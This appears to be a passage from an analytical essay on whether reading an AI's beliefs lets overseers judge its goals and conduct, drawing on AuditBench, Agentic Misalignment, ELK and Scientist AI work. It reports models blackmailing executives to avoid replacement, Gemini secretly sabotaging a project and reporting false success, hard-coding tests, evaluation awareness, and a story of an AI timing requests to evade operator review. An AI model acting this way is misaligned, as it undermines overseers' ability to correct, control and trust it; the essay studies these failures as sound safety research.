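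Goals that arise in ordinary training will probably be harder to report, partly because nobody will have described them to the model. In AuditBench, some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from examples of it. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of investigations of the document-trained models but improved results only modestly for the others. A model that has read a description of its own behaviour can repeat it without any introspection, but one that came to value passing tests because doing so earned reward has no such text to draw on.

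Planted behaviours are also recent additions to an otherwise ordinary model, and adapters may partly learn to report what has changed. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours. When they planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, compared with zero without an adapter. A goal that formed gradually during a frontier model's training would be more like the second case, because developers would have no version of the finished model that lacked it.

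False reports would be harder to recognise as well. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. In the original study, ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the models' answers reported some kind of sandbagging, without describing the specific behaviour. But so did 15.8% of answers from models with quite different planted behaviours. The researchers could interpret the 33.0% only because they had those other models for comparison.

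There is some reason to expect self-reports to become more accurate as models grow. With adapters, the rate of correct reports of planted behaviours rose from 37.7% in a very small Qwen model to 77.3% in one more than twenty times larger. But scale alone did not make these models describe themselves accurately, since the rate stayed below 10% at every size without adapters.

Until self-reports are more reliable, a confession is more useful to overseers than a denial. If an AI says it hard-codes answers when it sees a test file, overseers can give it test files and check whether it does. They have no comparable test for a claim that it would never do anything they disapprove of, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest it might well say this whatever its goals.

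## Would what is learned today hold when the AI meets a new situation?

Overseers can check an AI's confession about test files because they can make as many test files as they like. They can't do the same for situations that are dangerous to create or that nobody has thought of. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from each way its surroundings might change to a policy, which is a rule for acting on what the agent observes. Training and testing cover a small part of this map, and overseers have to guess the rest.

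One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a station's instruments. While the instruments work, an AI that reports the readings and an AI that reports the weather give the same answers. Then the wind gauge jams so that it always shows no wind, and the AI finds out. An AI that reports the weather will now estimate the wind from the other measurements, but one that reports the readings will keep saying there is no wind.

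Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent's policies serve the developers' measure in training but a different one in some new situation. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous if the same policies are best by both measures throughout it. Their proof about honesty applies a more general result that, in an ambiguous environment, a training method that does not favour some equally capable agents over others may produce one that later pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, so that incompetence cannot explain the failure.

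*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the classic demonstration. An agent in a simple game earned reward by opening boxes with keys, and in training it was always short of keys. When the game contained far more keys than it could use, the agent kept skilfully collecting them.

### The same agent with a harder bug

The coding agent with w = 0.5 shows that behavior can change like this while the goal stays the same. On the original task it fixes the bug, because trying to fix it is worth 0.6 and hard-coding is worth 0.475. Suppose the next bug is harder, and the agent thinks a proper fix has only a 0.3 chance of working while hard-coded answers would pass the tests with probability 0.99. The fix is now worth 0.3 and hard-coding 0.495, so the agent hard-codes, even though it has reported its probabilities honestly on both tasks.

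From the original task, the overseers know that w is at most 0.63. If they ask for the agent's probabilities on the harder task before it starts, they can work out that it will hard-code if w is above 0.3/0.99, or about 0.30. Since w could be above or below that threshold, they know that their evidence does not settle what the agent will do. That warning is useful, but they get it only by reading the agent's beliefs about the new task. To predict the choice, they would need a better estimate of w. In this example, then, the critics' claim about conduct follows from their claim about goals.

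Giving the agent more accurate beliefs would not make it behave better. If it had wrongly thought that hard-coding would pass the harder task's tests only half the time, it would have valued hard-coding at 0.25 and tried to fix the bug. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan with a learned world model and a learned reward model. Improving the world model should reduce incompetent mistakes, but if the reward model is wrong, it can also make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently for the wrong thing.

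### An AI that never meant to deceive

In the bug example, both options are known from the start. Soares is more worried about options that an AI discovers for itself, and he describes a problem he calls deep deceptiveness. He imagines an AI trained to drop any thought that looks like the start of a plan to deceive its developers. It is designing a microscopic organism, and it sends instructions to a laboratory where people carry out its experiments. It notices that long lists of instructions lead to long delays. The operators review long lists before starting work, but the AI doesn't consider this explanation because thinking about review is too close to thinking about how to avoid it.

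However, the AI has learned to investigate obstacles. It finds that the delays depend on the length and novelty of the instructions and somehow involve the operators, and then its training blocks the next thought. Another part of the system detects that work has stalled and restates the problem in an abstract form, a technique that has often helped before. The result is a network of points and weighted links, like the ones the AI uses for strategy games. Some of the weights represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. An ordinary search through the network finds a good plan, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen smaller requests first. The AI has found a way around its overseers' review without having a thought that its training would block as deceptive.

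Each step was a useful habit, and developers could not remove such habits without making the AI much worse at its job. Soares's explanation is that avoiding review really would help the AI do what it is trying to do, and a system good at finding useful facts will tend to find this one too. Reading the AI's beliefs a week earlier would have revealed no plan to deceive anyone, and the AI could have honestly said it had none.

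Soares admits that the details are fanciful. He sees two solutions in principle, which are to build an AI with aims that deception would not in fact serve, or to understand the AI's thinking well enough to be sure that it never combines its habits in this way.

Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu, a co-author of the ELK report, objected that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than just penalising deceptive behaviour. The AI's network contains information about how carefully each operator checks. If overseers could get an honest answer from it, they could ask whether the new schedule made review less likely and learn that it did. Soares replied that the AI might understand its own workings and not care to report them, but this reply assumes the AI is not honest. The story is therefore a good argument against relying on old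 readings and against training an AI simply to avoid suspicious thoughts, but a much weaker one against belief access that covers every new plan before the AI carries it out.

### When capabilities outrun the tools

Overseers would need their tools to keep working as the AI changed, and Soares doubts the tools would. He expects AI systems to reach a point where their capabilities generalise far beyond their training but their alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented birth control.

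Part of the argument is that a learner can find out a lot from the world about how to achieve things, but little about what to achieve. If an engineer has false beliefs about steel, her bridges will fall down, but if she builds sound bridges for a bad purpose, they will stay up. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that fits this argument. It shows that an agent that acts optimally however its environment shifts must have learned the environment's true causal structure. The theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, so it does not show that the agent must also learn the right goal.

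Soares considers the reply that developers who can judge consequences well could keep training an AI with their feedback until it is both capable and good. He answers that this assumes most of the AI's gains in ability come from training. Much of what humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes, and an AI might likewise acquire abilities in ways its developers' feedback does not shape.

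This is why he doubts that developers could quickly train out bad behaviour they had caught. He thinks the elicitor may fall behind because the AI may form concepts the elicitor cannot follow. He imagines researchers who scan mammals' brains throughout their evolution and come to understand the visual cortex well. Then one species develops language and begins to think about topology, and the researchers' tools are suddenly inadequate. To keep up, the elicitor would have to be very capable itself, and developers would have to keep it honest through the same transition.

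Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of *Truthful AI*, replied that his paper was not meant to solve this problem. He called the idea that fully truthful AI might help with alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan".

Christiano disputed the argument. He said Soares's point about concepts seemed to mean either that ELK might not be solved or that a reporter must also follow knowledge the AI gains outside training, and his group already works on such cases. The group plans to update the reporter along with the model, so that developers start each small step of training with a reporter that worked just before, rather than treat the reporter as a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind. It also describes specific ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as longer chains of valid deduction or trial and error after deployment, and asks whether a proposed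 solution would still work in those cases. Christiano saw no fatal problems in the cases he could describe, and found Soares's argument too vague to test. Another participant objected that describing the problem concretely might be the hardest part of solving it, in which case a method that begins with concrete failures could miss the problem.

Christiano is right about the tools. Critics who grant for the sake of argument that developers can access an AI's beliefs can't then object that the tools will stop working. Soares did not grant this, so he is not being inconsistent, but his argument that the tools will stop working is a reason to doubt that developers will achieve that access.

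Christiano's answer does not resolve the part about goals. If the reporter keeps up perfectly, overseers will have an accurate account of what a much more capable AI believes about situations it never met in training. But their evidence about what it will choose will still come from the old situations. This would be true even if the AI improved slowly, though overseers would then have more time to gather new evidence.

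### Conduct under pressure

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, describes how 16 models behaved under two kinds of pressure. Each model handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, the company had also given the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that its managers were now abandoning. The table shows how often some of the models tried to blackmail the executive. Each figure for models under pressure is based on 100 runs.

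| Model | No threat, no conflict | Threat of replacement | Threat and conflicting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 15% |

None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, so overseers who saw only those runs would have had no reason to distrust any of them. Adding a threat of replacement would have revealed the problem in Opus 4 but not in GPT-4.1, which blackmailed only when it also had a conflicting goal. The models often stated in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. Three safety instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

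The researchers had adjusted these scenarios until blackmail looked like the only way for the model to protect its goal. They say that models preferred ethical means when these were available, and that they knew of no such blackmail in real use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios.

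Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in newer models using new scenarios. In one, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project to remove an AI's internal representations of introspection. It reads old messages showing that it had objected to the removal out of concern for the AI's welfare, and that the project's leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, and in another eight it interfered but told the team. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of 20 runs.

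In one run, Gemini zeroed out the data that specified what the training job should remove, so the job finished normally but removed nothing. It then reported success. Before releasing the result, the project's leader asked whether the job had used the approved data, and Gemini admitted that it had not. Its honest answer to a direct question is somewhat reassuring, but Gemini had already sabotaged the job and left that out of its report.

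An AI's behavior can also vary a good deal within one scenario. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a payment to himself. In one run it deleted the record of the payment when he asked. In another it refused to send investors his misleading figure, and in a third it warned the investors while he was away, although he had told it to stop. The runs were not identical, because another AI improvised the parts of the people in the scenario. Still, an overseer who had watched only one of these runs would have been misled about the others.

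Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and tailored some of them to particular models. Their figures, from only 20 runs each, show that a behaviour recurs but are too imprecise to rank the models.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

A model may behave well in a test because it believes that it is being tested. This belief, called evaluation awareness, is therefore one of the most useful for an overseer to read. Anthropic examined it in 500 further runs of the blackmail scenario with Opus 4. In a notice, Anthropic asked the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 21.4% of runs, the model wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed in 55.1% of those. In 64.8% of runs, it wrote that it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed in only 6.5% of those. In the remaining runs, it did not state a view.

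Opus 4 blackmailed in about 19% of the runs in which it said whether it thought the situation was real, but the rate was almost three times as high when it said the situation was real. A developer who did not know what the model believed might use the 19% figure to predict its behavior in real use. Knowing this one belief would greatly change how the developer interpreted the test.

The comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference. Anthropic warns that what a model writes in its reasoning may not reflect what it believes. The model also decided for itself whether each scenario was real, so whatever led it to call one real might also have made it more likely to blackmail. Raising the question may also have changed its behaviour. Without the notice, it blackmailed in at least 86% of runs whenever it faced replacement.

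Evaluation awareness has since become a practical problem for testers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. More realistic tests may not fully solve this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which people probably don't yet use AI. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test, however convincing the details are.

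Testers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may suspect tests less often or only mention its suspicions less often. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a broader habit that includes evaluation awareness. Models with this habit reason about oversight and feedback that lie outside a scenario's story. OpenAI, which worked with Apollo on this research, warns that such reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought.

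Researchers can also look in a model's activations for the belief that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use in 35 open-weight models, usually working best a little before the middle of the network. When the researchers altered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at three layers, its score for telling the two apart fell from 0.676 to 0.552, where guessing scores 0.5. A similar change in a random direction did not have this effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites other work in which altering a model's activations made it act more as it would in real use. If these methods became reliable, developers could find out whether a model thinks it is being tested and see what it does when it no longer thinks so.

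Even if overseers could tell perfectly whether an AI believed it was in a test, they would not know how to correct the test result for that belief. Opus 4 behaved much better when it said that it was in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs on the fictional research project, and secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made any difference, but unlike Opus 4, Gemini did not behave better in the runs where it mentioned a test.

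*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers a reason why models might behave differently when they think they are being tested. A model that wants to conceal a bad goal should behave well, but one that wants to please researchers may misbehave if it thinks they hope to find misbehaviour. The paper reports that training models to be more sycophantic also made them better at detecting signs of a test. In gpt-oss-20b, strengthening features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. Both kinds of model could honestly report that they believe they are in a test. Overseers would need to know which goal a model had before they could say whether the test made it look better or worse than it is.

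### Can a model predict what it will do?

Overseers could also describe a new situation to an honest AI and ask what it would do. If the coding agent knew that its w was 0.5, it could predict and report that it would hard-code a bug it had only a 0.3 chance of fixing. But the AI in Soares's story could not have predicted its own conduct. If its operators had asked whether it would ever arrange its requests to avoid review, it would have sincerely answered no.

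Blandfort and Pawar found that current models predict their own behaviour poorly, even in situations that researchers can describe exactly. One of their nine evaluations used Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios. The table compares the correlations between prediction and behaviour in that evaluation with the averages.

| Basis of the prediction | Agentic misalignment | Average |
|---|---|---|
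| The model's answer, given a description | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| The model's answer, given the exact test questions | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| The model's behaviour in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Other models' behaviour in the same situations | 0.30 | 0.53 |

For agentic misalignment, watching a model in similar scenarios was far more informative than asking it what it would do. The same method did badly in most of the other evaluations, so this does not seem to be a general rule. The behaviour of other models was the best guide on average, but it is available only if someone has already put those models in the situation, so it cannot help with one that no AI has met.

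Models did somewhat better when Blandfort and Pawar gave them two situations and asked which was more likely to produce the behaviour. The average correlation rose to 0.22, though the models still saw only descriptions of the situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a comparison is easier to answer candidly because the model does not have to state an incriminating rate. Overseers could use these answers to decide which situations to test first, but not to estimate how often the model would misbehave.

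Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train four models to predict their own behaviour, using records of what each model had done. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

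These results don't rule out that a more self-aware AI could do much better. But Blandfort and Pawar used public benchmarks, which they think should have made the questions easier for the models than questions about situations nobody has written about.

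## Could overseers judge the consequences if the AI told them everything it believes?

Suppose an AI could predict its own actions and everything else that would follow from its plans, and it reported all of this honestly. Its overseers would still have to decide whether to let it go ahead.

Imagine a government asks an honest AI how to prevent banking crises. The AI proposes replacing the country's banks with an automated network that matches savers with borrowers, and officials can ask the AI anything before deciding.

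The overseers might not think of the right question. They ask about growth, inflation and unemployment, and the answers are good. Nobody asks whether a later government could go back to ordinary banks. If asked, the AI would have said that it believes this would be impossible, because within ten years hardly anyone would know how to run one.

Overseers might also ask a good question and not understand the answer. For example, an official might ask what will prevent crises, when the true answer concerns a pattern across millions of contracts for which economists have no concept. The AI can tell her that the network of contracts spreads risk. This is accurate but incomplete, and it won't help her decide whether the network would survive a war.

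The officials might also understand exactly what would happen and not know whether they want it. For example, the AI might forecast that in thirty years people will be twice as rich on average and that very few of them will own a business. Two officials could accept this forecast and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

More candour from the AI would help with the question nobody asked. Evans and colleagues wanted a truthful system to share everything relevant it knows, and such a system would have mentioned that the change was permanent. But an AI that told the officials everything it believes would produce more than they could read. It would have to select what is relevant, and that depends on what the officials care about. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had a similar problem with the agents' transcripts, and left much of the selection to AI models.

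Experiments on honesty, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, test whether models tell the truth, but not whether people who hear the truth make better decisions. To test that, researchers could show people plans whose results are already known, give half of the people true answers about the plans, and count how many bad plans each group approves. But the test would cover only plans that someone understands well enough to grade.

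### Asking only simple questions

Christiano and colleagues hope that overseers can avoid most of this through narrow elicitation, which covers only clear questions that people already understand. They accept that important things may happen that nobody knows how to ask about. They compare keeping people safe to protecting the diamond in the SmartVault, and argue that borderline cases should not matter much, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

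Overseers care most about why things look fine. Suppose the AI predicts that cameras will show people living normal lives. The ordinary explanation is that they are, but the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors trained to look happy, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, someone worked to make the scene look normal. Overseers need to learn that the ordinary explanation is false, but they do not need the real one. Christiano and colleagues would accept an AI that said it was a coincidence that the scene looked normal.

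Overseers can set aside some old puzzles about identity. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06, choosing parts that match. Overseers only need to know why the chair looks the same, not whether it is still the same chair. An AI that said nothing had happened to the chair would clearly be wrong.

The AI would not have to teach its overseers new concepts either. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI can say that miasma was present, since that is how the overseers explain such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should not blame miasma. Christiano and colleagues admit that the right answers are less clear in this example because the overseers' theory is wrong.

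The officials could therefore ask three standard questions: whether people will have enough to eat, whether the records showing this will be genuine, and whether a later government could change course. They would not need to understand the pattern in the contracts. Later generations would decide whether a country should want so few business owners.

### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

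An AI that chooses between actions still needs a way to score them, and some of their effects may come centuries later. Asking the AI how good those effects would be goes far beyond narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues propose building the score from a long series of small judgements. They call the proposal rough and offer it mainly to show how narrow elicitation could be enough.

It works like this for an official who is using the AI:

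1. The AI considers many possible actions, each of which leads to a different predicted future. Most of these futures contain a version of the official as she would be tomorrow.
2. She compares these versions by asking simple questions about the next 24 hours. In one future tomorrow's version has eaten, and in another she has missed a meal.
3. She chooses the version she would most like to judge in her place. She can also choose somebody else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would be wiser.
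4. That delegate chooses the next delegate from the same set of futures. The delegate does not exist yet, so the AI predicts her choice.
5. After a great many rounds, the AI predicts how much the last delegate would like each action available today, and takes the one she likes best.

Write H_n for the nth delegate and V_n(h) for how much that delegate would like to hand over to candidate h. Then

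H_(n+1) = the candidate h with the highest V_n(h)

score(a) = how much H_limit, the last delegate, likes action a.

Because the future is uncertain, each step would in practice choose a probability distribution over people, and a person drawn at random from it would rate the candidates for the next step. Christiano and colleagues think the difficulties this raises can be resolved, though not easily.

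The official never has to look more than a day ahead, but the score still covers the far future because later delegates have had time to learn. If she doesn't know whether she wants a country with few business owners, she can pass the question to the next delegate, and so on until it reaches one who knows.

Christiano and colleagues think an AI can assume that future people will want to be safe and will not want to have lost all their power, even though they do not expect it to predict in detail what someone will think after generations of delegation. So the AI should protect those people, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for instructions. An AI that wanted power for itself would also have to plan through a long series of future copies, so they hope an equally capable AI could reason about a long series of delegates.

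The proposal depends on stronger versions of the four assumptions that narrow elicitation needs. Keeping people safe must be easy even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence. While the AI waits for people to decide what is good, it must provide the basics as present-day morality understands them, and doing so must be compatible with gaining resources. Both the AI and the people involved must also be capable of reasoning at least as complex as the proposal itself.

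The willingness to wait is partly a political assumption. Someone who thinks that present-day morality permits a terrible wrong, perhaps in how we treat animals, may not want a powerful AI to let it continue for a century. The assumption about reasonable people also has to hold for every delegate, not just the first, and small errors could add up. Suppose each daily handover had a one in a thousand chance of going to somebody with worse judgement, and nobody corrected these mistakes. The chance of getting through thirty years without one would be less than 1 in 50,000.

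Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since anyone who hopes to become wiser depends on each day's choices about what sort of person to be tomorrow. This is a fair answer for ordinary human errors, which people often notice and correct, but it is less convincing for errors in the AI's predictions. The same AI predicts every delegate and could repeat the same mistake each time. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes a loosely similar problem in a training method that scores each forecast against the next one. If the forecasts share a bias, such as optimism, it compounds along the chain. That method at least scores the final forecast against the real outcome. The delegation proposal has no such check before the AI acts, because the later delegates do not exist.

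### The paperclip advertisement

Narrow elicitation can reveal that everyone is dead even though the cameras show happy people. But Christiano and colleagues admit that it has a serious weakness, because it cannot distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7. She has no explanation beyond randomness. Even if tiny machines in Bob's brain made him say 7, the AI may still report that the number was random.

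In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He has eaten well every day since seeing the advertisement, and nothing in his deliberations looks wrong. At each step he would happily have trusted the next day's version of himself to judge for him, so the last version approves of the paperclips and the AI concludes that it should help.

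The proposed remedy relies on the fact that such influence is rare unless somebody selects for it. Before the viewer sees any advertisement, he has no strong preference among those he might see. The AI can take all the futures that seem equally good to him at that point and average the ratings his later selves would give. Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. After seeing any of 999 of them, he would rate a world full of paperclips at −1, but after seeing the one the marketer chose, he would rate it at +1. The average is −0.998, so the AI should not help to bring that world about, and nobody has to notice the manipulation or work out how it happened to reach that conclusion.

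Calculating such an average requires the AI to say what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether overseers could get this information even if narrow elicitation were solved. The AI would also need to anticipate the marketer's methods, at least in the abstract.

The average can give the wrong answer too. People think clearly in the air they are used to, but they might slowly lose their minds in most other mixtures of gases. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres could conclude that madness was the proper result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues would therefore allow exceptions that give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. The average would also count against good influences that are rare, such as the one book in a thousand that would correctly persuade its reader that a common practice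 is cruel. Somebody has to decide which unusual influences improve people's judgement and which corrupt it, and simple questions about food and safety do not settle that.

The AI itself could also manipulate future people, because making them feel satisfied may be easier than serving them well. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having someone outside a predicted future rate it, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the people inside. This protection weakens if the future is too strange for the outsider to assess. She may be tempted to judge it by whether its inhabitants seem happy, which they would if they had been successfully manipulated.

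### Plans that nobody can check by reading them

Soares doubts that overseers could vouch, just by inspecting it, for a plan powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI. In one of his examples, the plan is an enormous string of bits, which a reviewer decodes into instructions for making DNA. The DNA supposedly codes for a protein factory that would help build a factory for microscopic machines. The reviewer would struggle to confirm that the DNA does this and nothing else.

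He adds that a real plan has branches, with later steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. The AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, and decide what to make once it has seen the results. Nobody can review the later steps because the AI has not chosen them yet. A reviewer who approves the proposal is trusting how the AI will think and what it will count as a good result.

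Soares focuses on such drastic plans because he expects an early advanced AI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If progress is more gradual, overseers could approve smaller plans and see how they turn out.

Christiano and colleagues think overseers can judge a plan without following all of it. They describe a complicated factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania. The overseers can ask whether it will make tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. If an honest AI says yes, they can stop construction even if they have no idea how the factory works.

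Asking the AI what it believes works well in the DNA example if the AI knows what the DNA will do. A reviewer who cannot interpret any of the DNA can ask the AI whether it will make anything besides the protein factory, and whether the result will kill people.

This answer works less well for the laboratory example. Before the experiments, the AI can only give a probability that the work will end badly, and that probability depends partly on what it will choose to do later. Overseers could ask again before each choice if the AI waited for them. Otherwise, they must rely on its forecast of its own choices, and Blandfort and Pawar found that current models make such forecasts poorly.

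Simple questions also rarely have answers as clear as the one about the drones. If overseers ask whether a plan will cause any deaths, a truthful answer for almost any large construction project is "probably". The overseers then have to decide how much extra risk they will accept, and compared with what.

### A system that only predicts

The overseers' judgement is easiest to examine on its own when the AI's goals are not a concern. In 2012, researchers were discussing two kinds of AI that come close to this. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A tool AI works out the options and displays them, as a route planner does, and leaves the choice to its user.

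*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent version called Scientist AI, which builds theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate probabilities. Scientists could use it in their research, and developers could use it to study how to build safer AI or to block dangerous actions by other systems. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains the design in terms of three ingredients of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the means a system has to act on the world). The goal is to have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two.

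*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on oracles, including a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and others, as trying to contain a superintelligence that already exists. The paper instead proposes training a system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

The developers label most training text as a record that somebody made a claim, and reserve different wording for facts they have verified and for hypotheses about the world. Users can then ask whether a claim is true instead of what a person would say about it. The developers also never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, so training does not favor predictions for their influence on people.

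Bengio and colleagues support this with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in ten million. The bound follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. The paper argues that they are, but does not measure them.

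In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses the game of Go to explain why R should be small. If about one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, someone playing at random has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding them all. A predictor that manipulated people into giving it power would need a similarly long run of well-chosen errors. But Go programs trained to win do find the good moves, so the argument depends on C staying small, and that depends on nothing in the training rewarding manipulation, even by accident.

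Suppose all of this works. Somebody still has to tell the system what counts as harm. In the 2026 design, people describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, and a guardrail compares the predicted probability of H if an action goes ahead with its probability if nothing happens. It measures the difference in log-odds:

increase = logit P(H | act) − logit P(H | do not act), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

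The guardrail blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold that people have set.

If the officials define H as mass unemployment, and the predictor puts its probability at 5% with or without the new financial network, the increase is 0 and the plan passes any threshold above zero. If they instead define H as the country losing the ability to go back to ordinary banks, and the network raises the probability of that from 10% to 60%, the increase is about 2.6 and a threshold of 2 would block the plan. The predictor has the same beliefs in both cases, so the decision depends on which harm the officials thought to name.

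Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing H is a very difficult normative question, and they do not resolve it. They say a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect H is good enough for their purposes because the predictor is never optimised for or against it.

The 2025 proposal makes the officials' job somewhat easier. They could write a vague rule, such as a ban on serious harm, and the system would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of it. Bengio and colleagues see this as a cautious way to handle ambiguous norms. However, the system would block more harmless actions as the number of readings grows, and it would not protect against a harm that no plausible reading covers.

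The predictor could not tell the officials whether an outcome is good. In the 2026 design, a sentence such as "torture is wrong" enters the data as something a person said. Bengio and colleagues promise accuracy only for claims that are definitely true or false, and say the system is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth. It could forecast how many people would own businesses in thirty years and how many would mind, which might well help the officials decide. Missing concepts also remain a problem, since the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in natural language.

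Bengio has a cautious answer to such gaps. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor might fail to mention something it knows, but anything it stated with high confidence would be reliable. If it is unsure whether an action is harmful, he says, people should not take that action. This is sensible when doing nothing is safe, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis. In a country where the banks are already failing, rejecting every uncertain plan might be more dangerous than trying one.

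Sometimes two different predictions would both be accurate. If the system announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank is sound, they may leave their money there and the bank will survive. Honesty does not determine which announcement to make. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to code outside the predictor, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower probability of H. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, and having a second copy check whether revealing that answer would be harmful. Both methods require people to have specified what counts as harm.

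In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that if honesty leads to safety, "we can reduce the problem to how we train a system to be honest". Few advocates have said this so plainly, and his technical work claims much less. The 2026 paper leaves out harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse an honest predictor. When someone at his talk asked how the system would know about human values, Bengio replied that defining right and wrong should be a social choice and that humans would set the red lines. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build Scientist AI, has appointed a prominent board partly for this reason. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system. For instance, the predictor would estimate the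 benefits and harms of installing a software patch before an AI agent installed it. The paper also recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

The definition of harm would matter much more if the predictor became part of an agent. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, writes that Bengio now believes the honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice, and some think it may arrive too late to matter. A system that only answers questions does not search for gaps in H, but an agent that looked for effective plans and kept those that passed the guardrail might find them without intending to, just as the SmartVault's search could find plans that fooled the camera. If H covered deaths and unemployment but not the loss of ordinary banks, the agent would have no reason to avoid plans that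 made the change permanent.

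## Can access to beliefs be used to correct an AI's goals step by step?

Developers who noticed that their definition of harm left out the loss of ordinary banks could add it and try again. Defenders of belief access can give a similar reply to the critics' claim about goals. They can accept that an AI's beliefs do not reveal its goal, but argue that developers can improve the goal without a full account of it. Developers would train a model, read its beliefs to find a fault, change the training and check again.

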